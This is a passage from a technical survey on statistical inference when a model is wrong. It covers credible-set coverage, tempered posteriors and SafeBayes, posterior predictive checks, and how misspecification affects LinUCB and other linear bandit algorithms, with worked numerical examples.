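where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The sample size cancels out, so collecting more data neither helps nor harms, unlike with a constant offset. If the true variance were 1/4, the interval would be twice as wide as necessary and would cover the temperature 99.99% of the time.

Dependence between observations has the same effect. If the noise variance really is 1 but a faulty logger records every reading four times, the average of $n$ records again has variance $4/n$, and coverage is again 67%.

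Frazier and colleagues measured such a shortfall in a simulated regression with 100 observations and three coefficients. The model assumed constant noise, but the actual noise was larger when the first input was far from zero. Over 1,000 data sets, the nominal 95% interval for the first coefficient contained the true value only 68.6% of the time. But coverage was only about 84% even when the noise was constant, so the wrong noise model explains only part of the shortfall.

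### A regression that gets worse with more models

The results above describe large samples, and a posterior on a wrong model can take a very long time to reach that stage. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with ordinary linear regression. Their agent averages over models with up to 50 or 100 input variables, each with standard priors, and the true outcome depends on only four:

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}.$$

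Each observation depends on the toss of a fair coin. If it lands heads, all the inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the inputs are independent Gaussian variables and the noise has variance 1/20. The models use a constant noise variance, which is wrong here, but the class does contain the true regression function. The best-fit parameter combines that function with a noise variance of 1/40, the correct average.

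Averaged over 30 runs, the posterior put its weight on models with far too many variables. Up to about 100 observations, its squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best model in the class. It was also overconfident, because its actual squared error was larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but this took many more observations with 100 candidate variables than with 50. In a control experiment with constant noise and no artificial zeros, standard Bayesian inference performed very well, and adding candidate variables made almost no difference.

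Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to the way the posterior predicts, which is by averaging many Gaussian distributions. This average, or mixture, need not be Gaussian, so it can lie outside the model class. It can also give the data a higher probability than the best single model does, even if every model in it predicts the outcome poorly. Because Bayes' rule gives more weight to whatever makes the data probable, the posterior can stay spread over these models. The problem cannot arise if the class contains all mixtures of its members, but for regression such a class is impractically large.

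They deliberately chose difficult data, and they say further study is needed to learn whether real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly zero. Most other priors did not help, and neither did choosing the number of variables by cross-validation.

### Lowering the learning rate

Their remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, known as the learning rate:

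$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)\propto \pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior. With $\eta=1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta=0$ the agent never learns anything. Grünwald and van Ommen choose $\eta$ with a procedure called SafeBayes, which runs through the data in order and picks the value that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_i)\right].$$

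In a regression, $p_\theta(y_i)$ also depends on the inputs. The usual Bayesian criterion takes the logarithm of the averaged densities, so a mixture of individually poor models can score well. SafeBayes averages the logarithms instead, so each model in the mixture has to predict well by itself.

In the regression experiments, SafeBayes consistently chose rates $\eta$ below 1, and about 0.4 in a related polynomial example. It needed roughly twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same error, as expected when half the data carry almost no information. Choosing $\eta$ by the usual Bayesian criterion gave values near 1 and did not solve the problem.

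A lower learning rate also widens the credible set, because the large-sample covariance becomes $H^{-1}/(\eta n)$. For the thermometer with variance 4, the right rate is 1/4. The agent then gives four readings the weight of one, and coverage returns to 95%. In practice the true variance is unknown, so the agent has to estimate the rate.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested four ways of choosing $\eta$. In an example like the thermometer, all four worked when the variance was only slightly wrong. As the error grew, coverage under SafeBayes and one other method fell well below 95%. This is not very surprising for SafeBayes, which Grünwald and van Ommen designed for good predictions. The most reliable method overall, which Martin had helped to develop, resamples the data many times and adjusts $\eta$ until 95% of the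 resulting credible sets contain the original estimate. It has no formal proof of validity, and it takes a lot of computation because the agent must recompute the posterior for many data sets and rates.

A single learning rate widens the set by the same factor in every direction. If $H$ is the identity matrix and $J$ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, the first parameter needs a rate of 1/4 and the second a rate of 1. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports this problem in a model of interacting counts. Multiplying a calibrated rate by up to four caused substantial undercoverage, and the interaction parameter was generally more sensitive than the others. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the rate that makes the posterior closest to a Gaussian with a sandwich-type covariance. This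 rate tends to reduce undercoverage, but it is still a single number for all parameters.

### Correcting the covariance or changing the target

Frazier and colleagues correct every direction at once. They replace the log-likelihood with $-Q_n(\theta)$, where

$$Q_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{2n}\,m_n(\theta)^\top W_n(\theta)^{-1}m_n(\theta),\qquad m_n(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(\theta),$$

and $W_n$ is an estimate of $J$ from the data. They also include a factor that adjusts for the size of $W_n$. Near the estimate, $m_n(\theta)\approx-nH(\theta-\hat\theta)$, so $Q_n$ has curvature $nHJ^{-1}H$. The inverse of this is exactly the sandwich covariance $H^{-1}JH^{-1}/n$. In their regression experiment, this posterior had coverage close to 95% under the wrong noise model and about 97% under the correct one. The estimate of $J$ must suit the data, though. The simple sample covariance that they use for independent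 observations would miss the repeated readings of the faulty logger.

These corrections restore coverage of the best-fit parameter, which may not be the quantity of interest. Suppose the thermometer reads 0.1 degrees too high and its readings have variance 4, while the model assumes no offset and a variance of 1. A learning rate of 1/4, or the covariance correction, repairs only the second fault:

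| Readings | Best-fit value, ordinary posterior | Best-fit value, corrected | True temperature, ordinary posterior | True temperature, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 95% | 61% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 95% | 27% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 67% | 95% | 1% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 95% | below 0.1% | 0.1% |

The corrected interval keeps the true temperature for longer, but it closes on the same wrong value.

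Wu and Martin ran into this limit when they estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients begin to feel better. They fitted a logistic curve to data that followed a different curve. When the mismatch was mild, all four methods had reasonable coverage, but it declined as the sample grew. All four performed poorly when the mismatch was larger.

They then dropped the logistic model and replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a proposed threshold misclassifies patients. The threshold that minimises this loss is the one they wanted. Coverage with the resampling method reached 95% at every sample size they tried.

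*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews many such loss-based posteriors. Several reduce the influence of outliers, which is large under the Kullback–Leibler divergence because $-\log p_\theta(y)$ grows without limit as an observation becomes less probable. For the thermometer that sometimes sticks at 100, a robust loss could bring the estimate back towards 20 degrees. But changing the loss changes the quantity the agent learns, so the designer has to decide which quantity matters. The posterior's width also becomes arbitrary, since doubling the loss narrows the posterior without changing the loss's minimiser, so these methods need calibration too.

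### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced data like those observed. Gelman and Shalizi describe the procedure. The agent draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a new data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size for each draw, and compares the simulated data with the real data. The simulated data follow the distribution

$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y)=\int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

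For a test statistic $T$ that is large when the model fits poorly, the p-value is $\Pr(T(y^{\text{rep}})>T(y)\mid y)$. A value near zero means that the model would rarely produce data as extreme as $y$.

For the thermometer whose variance is 4 instead of 1, a suitable statistic compares the spread of the readings around their fitted mean with the spread that the model expects. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, derives the exact p-value of such a check under a flat prior:

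$$p=\Pr\left(\chi^2_n>\mathrm{RSS}/\sigma_0^2\right),$$

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, $\sigma_0^2$ the assumed variance and $\chi^2_n$ a chi-squared variable with $n$ degrees of freedom. Ten readings are enough to push this p-value below 0.05 in about 87% of runs.

A check can miss a wrong model if it uses an unsuitable statistic. A check based on the mean of the readings would always give a p-value of one half in this example, because the simulated means centre on the observed one. The spread of the readings would reveal little about the faulty logger, but the correlation between successive records would expose it. No check on these readings alone could detect a constant offset. Gelman and Shalizi therefore treat a high p-value as weak evidence for a model unless the check would probably have failed if the model were wrong. They also note that statisticians disagree about whether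 these checks have enough power.

A failed check does not show how far to widen the posterior. The learning rate does not appear in Le's formula, so the check gives the same p-value for every rate, although it does detect that the assumed variance is too small. When the variance is unknown and the prior is the standard uninformative one, the p-value doesn't depend on the data either. Le applied a rule proposed in 2024, which picks the smallest learning rate that passes the check. The rule typically chose the smallest rate available, and nominal 90% prediction intervals then covered 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a rate of 1.

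Gelman and Shalizi use checks to decide how to change the model. In a study of income and voting in the United States, they first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Plots of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that it did not, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states. This model failed to fit after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, but warns that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

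## Judging whether model error will break a linear bandit

An agent can still choose the right action after its uncertainty set has shrunk around the wrong parameter. In a linear bandit, a designer who can roughly estimate the model's errors can work out when the confidence ellipsoid becomes too small, and often whether the agent will then choose badly. The agent here is the optimistic one of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, which most papers call LinUCB and some call OFUL.

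### How model error enters the estimate

Let $\bar\theta$ be the parameter that minimizes the largest error over all actions. The expected reward of action $x$ is $\langle x,\bar\theta\rangle+e(x)$, with $|e(x)|\le\varepsilon$. No parameter is exactly right, so coverage here means that the set contains $\bar\theta$.

Write $e_s$ for the model error of the action played in round $s$. The agent observes $Y_s=\langle X_s,\bar\theta\rangle+e_s+\eta_s$, and inserting this into the least-squares formula gives

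$$\hat\theta_t-\bar\theta=V_t^{-1}\left(\sum_{s\le t}X_s\eta_s-\lambda\bar\theta+\sum_{s\le t}X_se_s\right).$$

The usual radius $\beta_t$ allows for the first two terms, which come from noise and regularisation, but not for the third. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, the third term has length

$$\Big\|\sum_{s\le t}X_se_s\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}}=\max_{\|u\|_{V_t}\le1}\sum_{s\le t}\langle u,X_s\rangle e_s\le\max_{\|u\|_{V_t}\le1}\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t}\langle u,X_s\rangle^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t}e_s^2}\le\varepsilon\sqrt t.$$

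The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because $\sum_s\langle u,X_s\rangle^2\le\|u\|_{V_t}^2\le 1$. So a radius of $\beta_t+\varepsilon\sqrt t$ is enough to keep $\bar\theta$ in the set with the original probability.

The extra term reaches this limit when the agent keeps playing one action whose error is $\varepsilon$. This worst case is not rare, because a bandit agent is supposed to settle on one action. If the agent plays several actions, errors of opposite sign can partly cancel.

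With noise of scale $R=1$, the usual radius is roughly $\sqrt{d\log t}$. The table compares it with the extra term for $d=10$ features.

| Rounds | $\sqrt{d\log t}$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt t$ for $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt t$ for $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 43,000 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 | 50 | 10 |

An error of 0.05 hardly matters for the first few thousand rounds. After a million rounds, though, the radius would have to be about five times as large to guarantee that the set contains $\bar\theta$. With an error of 0.01, the extra radius needed equals the usual radius only after about 1.4 million rounds.

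The two terms become equal sooner when noise is lower, because the usual radius is proportional to $R$. With $R=0.1$ and an error of 0.05, this happens after about 215 rounds. After $t$ plays of an action, the agent's uncertainty about its reward is roughly the radius divided by $\sqrt t$, so the extra term adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to that uncertainty, like the offset of the miscalibrated thermometer.

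### A model that always prefers the worse action

Suppose two actions each have a single feature. The first has feature 1 and a true mean reward of −1, and the second has feature 2 and a true mean reward of −0.5. The agent's model predicts a mean reward of $\theta$ for the first action and $2\theta$ for the second.

A value of $\theta=-1$ fits the first action exactly, and $\theta=-0.25$ fits the second. If the agent has played the actions $n_1$ and $n_2$ times, the least-squares fit, leaving out noise and regularisation, is

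$$\hat\theta=-\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1+4n_2},$$

which always lies between −1 and −0.25. But if $\theta$ is negative, $2\theta$ is lower than $\theta$, so every possible fit favours the first action, which is the worse one. The parameter with the smallest largest error is $\bar\theta=-0.5$. It predicts −0.5 for the first action and −1 for the second, which are the true rewards the wrong way round.

LinUCB first plays the second action, which is the better one, because its initial interval for $\theta$ includes positive values, for which that action looks better. Once the upper end of the interval falls below zero, the agent switches to the first action and loses 0.5 in every later round. With $R=\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and ignoring noise, the switch happens after 79 rounds. A robust agent would play the first action from the start, because any negative value in the set gives the second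 action the lower worst-case reward.

Under UCB-1, the second action would have its own slowly widening interval, so the agent would eventually try it again. In the linear model, both actions share one parameter, so every play of the first action also narrows the interval for the second.

This loss can occur even when the set contains $\bar\theta$, because $\bar\theta$ ranks the actions wrongly. Trying both actions more often does not help, since every mix of their data gives a negative fitted parameter. Adding a constant feature would solve the problem here, because the line $-1.5+0.5x$ passes through both rewards, but an exact fit is usually impossible when there are more actions than parameters.

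In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) use an example of this kind, with features 1 and 2 and a negative reward for the worse action, to prove that LinUCB's regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Their agent's radius already includes the extra term derived above, so they must also assume that the agent has played the worse action almost exclusively for an initial period. After that, the agent is very likely to keep playing it. With the usual radius, the agent in the example above ends up on the worse action even though it starts on the better one.

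### The price of relying on features

LinUCB can judge an action from its features without trying it many times, but this advantage makes it vulnerable to model error. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ on every linear problem, up to logarithmic factors, must have regret proportional to $T$ on some problem where only one action departs from the linear model.

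The proof uses an action that the algorithm almost never plays. Suppose the algorithm runs for $T=10^6$ rounds on a perfectly linear problem with one good action, whose mean reward is 0.5, and 1,000 inferior ones with mean reward 0. If its expected regret is at most $10\sqrt T=10{,}000$, it makes at most 20,000 inferior plays on average, because each one adds 0.5 to the regret. It therefore plays at least one of the 1,000 inferior actions no more than 20 times on average.

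By Markov's inequality, the algorithm plays this action at most 60 times with probability at least 2/3. It also makes at most 60,000 inferior plays in total with probability at least 2/3. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 1/3.

Suppose the mean reward of the neglected action rises to 1, making it the best, and everything else stays the same. Only the rewards from its few plays can reveal the change. There is some chance that these rewards look like those of the original problem, in which case the algorithm behaves as before, playing the formerly best action at least 940,000 times and losing 0.5 each time. The number of inferior actions in the construction grows with $\sqrt T$, so the limit on plays of the neglected action stays constant, and so does the chance of missing the change.

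That chance can be very small, because the bound on it shrinks exponentially with the number of plays. The theorem therefore describes how regret must grow with $T$ in the worst case, not typical losses. The construction also requires an error large enough to move an action from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Ghosh and colleagues quote an earlier result that, for small departures from linearity, LinUCB keeps its $d\sqrt T$ regret, multiplied by a constant that measures how much the linear approximation distorts the rewards.

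An algorithm that ignores the features and learns about each of the $N$ actions separately has regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$ whether or not the rewards are linear. In the example this is about 32,000, which is worse than 10,000 but far better than 470,000. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose testing for linearity before choosing between these approaches.

They also tried LinUCB on ratings from a public Yahoo data set for ranking search results. They grouped 20,000 rated items into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an action with 50 features. The errors of a linear fit averaged 0.15 and reached 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. LinUCB had considerably higher regret than an algorithm that ignored the features. A designer with similar data can estimate $\varepsilon$ from such a fit, because the largest error of any linear fit to the actions' mean rewards is an upper limit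 on $\varepsilon$.

### When large errors do no harm

Whether the agent chooses badly depends on more than the size of the errors. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives examples with two actions whose features are 3 and 1. The model predicts rewards of $3\theta$ and $\theta$, so any positive $\theta$ favours the first action.

In their first example, the true rewards are 20 and 3. The first action is fit exactly by $\theta=6.7$ and the second by $\theta=3$. Without noise, every least-squares fit is an average of these two values, weighted according to how often the agent has played each action. These averages are all positive, so every fit correctly selects the first action. The misspecification level is $\varepsilon=2.75$, much less than the difference of 17 between the rewards.

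They then change the rewards to 20 and 18. Now $\varepsilon$ is 8.5, more than four times the difference between the rewards. The model's predictions are very poor, 28.5 and 9.5 even at the parameter that minimizes the larger error. But the parameters that fit each reward exactly, 6.7 and 18, are both positive, so the agent still always chooses correctly.

If the rewards are swapped, so that the first action gives 18 and the second 20, all fits are still positive, but the first action is now the worse one and the agent loses 2 in every round by choosing it. A designer should also consider how far the true rewards could move before the model's choice becomes wrong. Rewards of 20 and 18 only need to move by 1 each, while rewards of 20 and 3 can each move by almost 3 without making the choice wrong.

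Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of reward vectors for which every fit selects the best action the robust observation region. For features 3 and 1, it consists of all pairs with $\mu_1>\mu_2>0$ or $\mu_1<\mu_2<0$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean rewards. They also give an exact test for any number of actions and $d$ features:

1. Choose $d$ actions whose feature vectors are linearly independent.
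2. Find the parameter that fits the mean rewards of these $d$ actions exactly.
3. Check that this parameter ranks the truly best action first.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of $d$ actions.

The problem lies in the robust region if and only if every check succeeds. The test works because any weighted least-squares fit is an average of these exact fits with non-negative weights, and if two parameters both rank an action first, so does every such average of them.

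For 10 actions and 2 features, the test requires at most 45 fits. For the 500 actions and 50 features of the Yahoo experiment, it would require about $10^{69}$, so a designer could only check a sample. A single failure would show that the problem lies outside the region, but passing every sampled check would not prove that it lies inside. The test also requires the true mean rewards, which a designer may know only approximately. Checking the extremes of a plausible range is enough, because each check is a set of linear inequalities in the rewards.

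For problems inside the region, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, provided the rewards are not on the region's boundary. A simpler algorithm picks a random action with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$ and otherwise plays the action with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and this bound depends on the differences between the rewards, not on the size of the model error.

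The result extends to bandits in which the available actions depend on an observed context, such as the type of user. The condition is stricter there because each exact fit has to select the best action in every context. There is also a version for multi-step problems.

An agent can still learn the best action in a problem outside the region. Suppose the features are 1 and 2 again, but the true rewards are −1 and 0.5. The parameter that fits the first action exactly is −1, which favours the worse action, and the one that fits the second exactly is 0.25, which favours the better action. The overall fit is positive only if the agent has played the second action more often than the first. An agent that follows its current estimate can therefore settle on either action, depending on how it starts. LinUCB starts with the second action because its initial set includes positive values. As long as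 it plays only that action, the model has no error on the rewards it observes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its set always contains 0.25, so it never switches.

Even inside the region, the agent can be badly wrong about actions it doesn't take. With rewards of 20 and 18, it settles on the first action and its parameter estimate approaches 6.7. It then predicts a reward of 6.7 for the second action, whose true reward is 18. This error doesn't reduce the agent's reward while the first action is available. But if an operator replaced the first action with a fixed reward of 10, the agent would choose the 10 over the second action.

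### Errors that shrink near the best action

Another way to recognise harmless errors is to compare each action's error with how far its reward falls short of the best. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, call this gap-adjusted misspecification. If $f$ is the true reward function and $f^*$ its maximum, they require a linear function $\langle x,w\rangle$ and a number $\rho<1$ such that

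$$|\langle x,w\rangle-f(x)|\le\rho\,\big(f^*-f(x)\big)\quad\text{for every action }x.$$

At the best action, the right-hand side is zero, so the linear function must be exact there. The worse an action is, the larger the error can be. If the best reward is 1 and $\rho=0.1$, the error can be up to 0.01 for an action with reward 0.9 and up to 0.08 for one with reward 0.2. The condition ensures that the linear function and the true reward function have the same best action. A weaker version also lets the linear function be off by a constant, which the agent can learn by adding a constant feature.

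An error limit of $\varepsilon$ that applies equally to all actions offers no such protection. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound showing that regret of order $\varepsilon T$ is unavoidable in the worst case. However long the agent learns, it may be unable to distinguish the best action from one that is worse by about $\varepsilon$.

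Under the gap-adjusted condition, the agent's regret limits the harm from model error. Let $r_t$ be the regret in round $t$ and $x^*$ the best action. The error at $X_t$ is at most $\rho r_t$, so

$$r_t\le\langle x^*-X_t,w\rangle+\rho r_t,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad r_t\le\frac{\langle x^*-X_t,w\rangle}{1-\rho}.$$

If the set contains $w$, the standard optimism argument bounds the numerator by the width of the set in the direction $X_t$. Model error then only multiplies the usual bound by $1/(1-\rho)$.

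But the set must still contain $w$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz step above, the model errors now add at most $\rho\sqrt{\sum_s r_s^2}$ to the required radius, instead of $\varepsilon\sqrt t$. This sum grows slowly if the agent soon stops playing poor actions. Liu, Yin and Wang use this kind of reasoning to show that LinUCB, with slightly different constants in the radius, keeps its regret of order $\sqrt T$ if $\rho$ is at most of order $1/(d\sqrt{\log T})$.

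They suggest that this covers most practical cases, because $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds. But their exact condition also divides this by $8d$. With 10 features, a million rounds and all other constants set to 1, $\rho$ can be at most about 0.004. The model's error on an action that is 0.5 worse than the best can then be at most about 0.002. They conjecture that a different algorithm could handle any $\rho$ below 1.

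Liu, Qiao and colleagues come closer to that goal with an algorithm that eliminates actions instead of shrinking a set of parameters. It tests the remaining actions in batches and drops those that are clearly worse. The actions that remain have rewards closer to the best one, so the model's errors on them are smaller and the next comparison can be more precise. The algorithm tolerates a $\rho$ of order $1/\sqrt d$ no matter how long it runs, and still has regret of order $\sqrt T$.

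*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, 2024) connects model error with learning from rewards that an adversary has tampered with. Under the gap-adjusted condition, the total model error over a run is at most $\rho$ times the regret, so an algorithm that tolerates limited tampering can also tolerate this error. The paper shows how to use any such algorithm for this purpose and develops a specialised one with optimal bounds.

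The two-action examples show that the gap-adjusted condition and the robust region cover different problems. The fifth column gives the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies the inequality above, and the gap-adjusted condition holds only if this $\rho$ is below 1.

| Features | True rewards | $\varepsilon$ | Difference in reward | Smallest $\rho$ | In robust region | LinUCB settles on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
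| 1, 2 | −1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No | Worse action |
| 1, 2 | −1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 0.83 | No | Better action |
| 3, 1 | 20, 3 | 2.75 | 17 | 0.22 | Yes | Better action |
| 3, 1 | 20, 18 | 8.5 | 2 | 5.7 | Yes | Better action |
| 3, 1 | 18, 20 | 10.5 | 2 | 21 | No | Worse action |

Liu, Yin and Wang's guarantee for LinUCB doesn't cover any of these cases. Even for rewards of 20 and 3, $\rho$ is 0.22, while their condition allows only about 0.03 with a single feature over a million rounds. Failing a published condition is therefore weak evidence that the agent will choose badly. A designer who has plausible values for the rewards can learn more by computing the exact fits.

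### Losing coverage when the model is right

In the examples so far, the linear model was wrong. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, study the opposite case, in which the rewards are exactly linear but the agent's set is too small to contain the true parameter reliably. They replace the radius $\beta$, which guarantees coverage, with an arbitrary fixed number $\alpha>0$. If the set of available actions is smoothly curved, like a ball or an ellipsoid, the regret is at most of order

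$$\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{dT},$$

up to slowly growing factors and a constant that depends on the shape of the action set. Since $\beta^2$ grows only with $\log T$, the average loss per round tends to zero for any fixed $\alpha$.

The standard argument for optimism fails here because the agent's prediction may be lower than the best true reward, so the proof relies on exploration instead. On a ball, the best action for a parameter points in the same direction as the parameter. The optimistic choice leans slightly towards directions the agent has explored less, and on a curved surface any such lean changes the action. The agent therefore keeps collecting data in every direction, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the amount in the least explored direction grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt t$.

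The estimate's error therefore shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, up to slowly growing factors. Near the best point of a curved surface, the reward lost is proportional to the square of this error, so the loss is of order $1/\sqrt t$ per round and $\sqrt T$ in total.

In the simulation, the actions formed a 10-dimensional ball, the valid radius was 20, and each run lasted 16,300 rounds. With a radius of 1.25 or less, the set missed the true parameter in almost every round, but regret still grew roughly as $\sqrt t$. A radius of 5 gave the lowest regret, about 40% lower than with the valid radius, even though the set missed the true parameter in about three quarters of the rounds. With the valid radius, the set never missed. An optimistic agent can therefore perform better with less coverage, but a robust agent would have no valid floor in the rounds when its set misses the true parameter.

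The result doesn't extend to action sets with corners. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give a counterexample in which the action set is a diamond with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm\tfrac12)$, and the true parameter is $(\tfrac14,1)$. The best action is the corner $(0,\tfrac12)$, with a reward of 0.5, while $(1,0)$ gives 0.25. With $\lambda=1$, a noise standard deviation of 1/8 and any radius up to 3/16, in about half of all runs the agent never plays the best action and loses at least 0.25 per round.

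The agent begins with one of the long corners, $(\pm1,0)$, because optimism adds more to the predicted reward of a longer vector. It soon learns that $(1,0)$ gives about 0.25. It has no data on the short corners, so it estimates their reward as zero, and optimism adds at most $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac3{16}\approx0.09$. This bonus never grows, because the radius is fixed and the agent collects no data in that direction. A valid radius would have to exceed 1 here, which would raise the bonus above 0.5 and make the agent try the short corners.

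When the model is correct, a larger radius or a curved action set can prevent this failure because the extra exploration brings the estimate closer to a true parameter. A wrong model has no true parameter, so exploration only brings the estimate closer to a best-fit parameter. In the example with rewards of −1 and −0.5, every best-fit parameter favours the worse action.

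## Widening the confidence ellipsoid or abandoning the linear model

A designer who expects model error has three options: enlarge the ellipsoid, use a method that works without knowing the size of the error, or ignore the features and learn about each action separately. The choice depends mainly on whether $\varepsilon$ is known, how many actions there are, and whether the available actions change over time.

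### Adding a known error to the score

A radius of $\beta_t+\varepsilon\sqrt t$ keeps the parameter $\bar\theta$ in the set, but it gives every direction the same allowance. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, calculate the allowance separately for each action. Their version of LinUCB plays

$$X_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\ \langle x,\hat\theta_t\rangle+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\varepsilon\sum_{s\le t}\left|x^\top V_t^{-1}X_s\right|.$$

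The first two terms are the usual LinUCB score. The third is the furthest that model errors of size $\varepsilon$ could have moved the prediction for $x$. It never exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt t\,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, the amount that the enlarged radius would add, and can be much smaller. Suppose the agent has played the action $(1,0)$ 10,000 times and $(0,1)$ 100 times. The enlarged radius adds about $10\varepsilon$ to the score of $(0,1)$, whereas the third term adds only about $\varepsilon$, because errors on the first action do not affect the prediction for the second. The third term requires extra computation, since each score now depends on all the actions played so far.

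The allowance matters most when the agent has to extrapolate. In a noiseless example from Lattimore and colleagues, the available actions change halfway through the run. In the first half, the agent can only play $(\varepsilon,0)$ in odd rounds and $(0,\varepsilon)$ in even rounds. The linear part of the reward has parameter $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, but model errors of $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ reverse the sign of both rewards, so the estimate approaches $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. In the second half, the agent chooses between $(2,1)$, whose true reward is 0.5, and $(0,0)$, whose reward is 0.

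With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a million rounds, ordinary LinUCB predicts −0.5 for $(2,1)$ and adds a bonus of 0.37. The total is below zero, so the agent plays $(0,0)$ for the rest of the run and learns nothing more. The modified rule adds another 3, so the agent tries $(2,1)$. This extra term is so large because an error of 0.1 on a feature of size 0.1 can shift a coefficient by 1.

The modified rule can also help in the earlier example with features 1 and 2 and rewards of −1 and −0.5, where ordinary LinUCB abandons the better action after 79 rounds. If the agent has played only the better action and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the allowance exactly cancels the negative prediction for both actions. Only the usual bonus remains, and it is larger for the better action, so the agent never switches as long as the noise stays within the usual bounds. But if the agent starts with a long run on the worse action,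 it still gets stuck there, as in the proof by Ghosh and colleagues.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the modified rule has regret of order

$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term overtakes the first after about $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or 100,000 rounds with 10 features and an error of 0.01.

Their lower bound shows that no algorithm can remove this second term in general, because the best action can be impossible to find from the features. Suppose 1,000 actions have feature vectors nearly at right angles to each other, which is possible with about 220 features. One action has a reward of $2\varepsilon$ and the others have zero. A linear model fits these rewards to within $\varepsilon$, but the rewards of the other actions don't indicate which one is best. Any algorithm needs about 500 tries on average to find it. In a much longer run, an agent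 can try every action, so this loss persists only when the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds.

A designer who doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can sometimes make it small instead. Liu, Wang and Singh (2020), in *Smooth Bandit Optimization*, divide the space of actions into small boxes and run a separate learner with the modified rule in each. If the reward function's slope changes at a limited rate, halving the width of a box divides the error of a linear fit by four. But more boxes mean less data for each learner. Their bound for a single learner has explicit constants, but these are too large for the bound to be used to predict regret. With 10 features, noise of scale 1 and a million rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

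A robust agent must enlarge the set and also subtract $\varepsilon$ from the worst-case average reward to get a valid lower bound, because even $\bar\theta$ can overestimate an action's reward by $\varepsilon$.

### Eliminating actions when the error is unknown

When the set of actions is fixed, Lattimore and colleagues use a method called phased elimination, which doesn't need $\varepsilon$. Each phase has four steps:

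1. Choose a small group of the remaining actions, and the proportions in which to play them, so that the data predict all remaining actions reasonably well.
2. Play them about $m$ times in total.
3. Fit a linear model to the data from this phase only.
4. Drop every action whose predicted reward is more than $4\sqrt{d\log(1/\alpha)/m}$ below the highest prediction, where $\alpha$ is a small failure probability. Then double $m$ and repeat.

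Because phased elimination plays actions in planned proportions, model error shifts any of its predictions by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$, or about 0.06 with $d = 10$ features and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$. With LinUCB, an error on a few frequently played actions can greatly distort the predictions for others, as it did for $(2,1)$.

A phase can still drop the best action, but it then keeps one whose reward is at most $2\varepsilon(1+2\sqrt d)$ lower (about 0.15 in this example). These losses can add up over the phases, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log(NT)}+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\log T$ for $N$ actions. If $\varepsilon$ is known, adding $4\varepsilon\sqrt d$ to the threshold keeps the best action with high probability and removes the $\log T$ factor from the second term.

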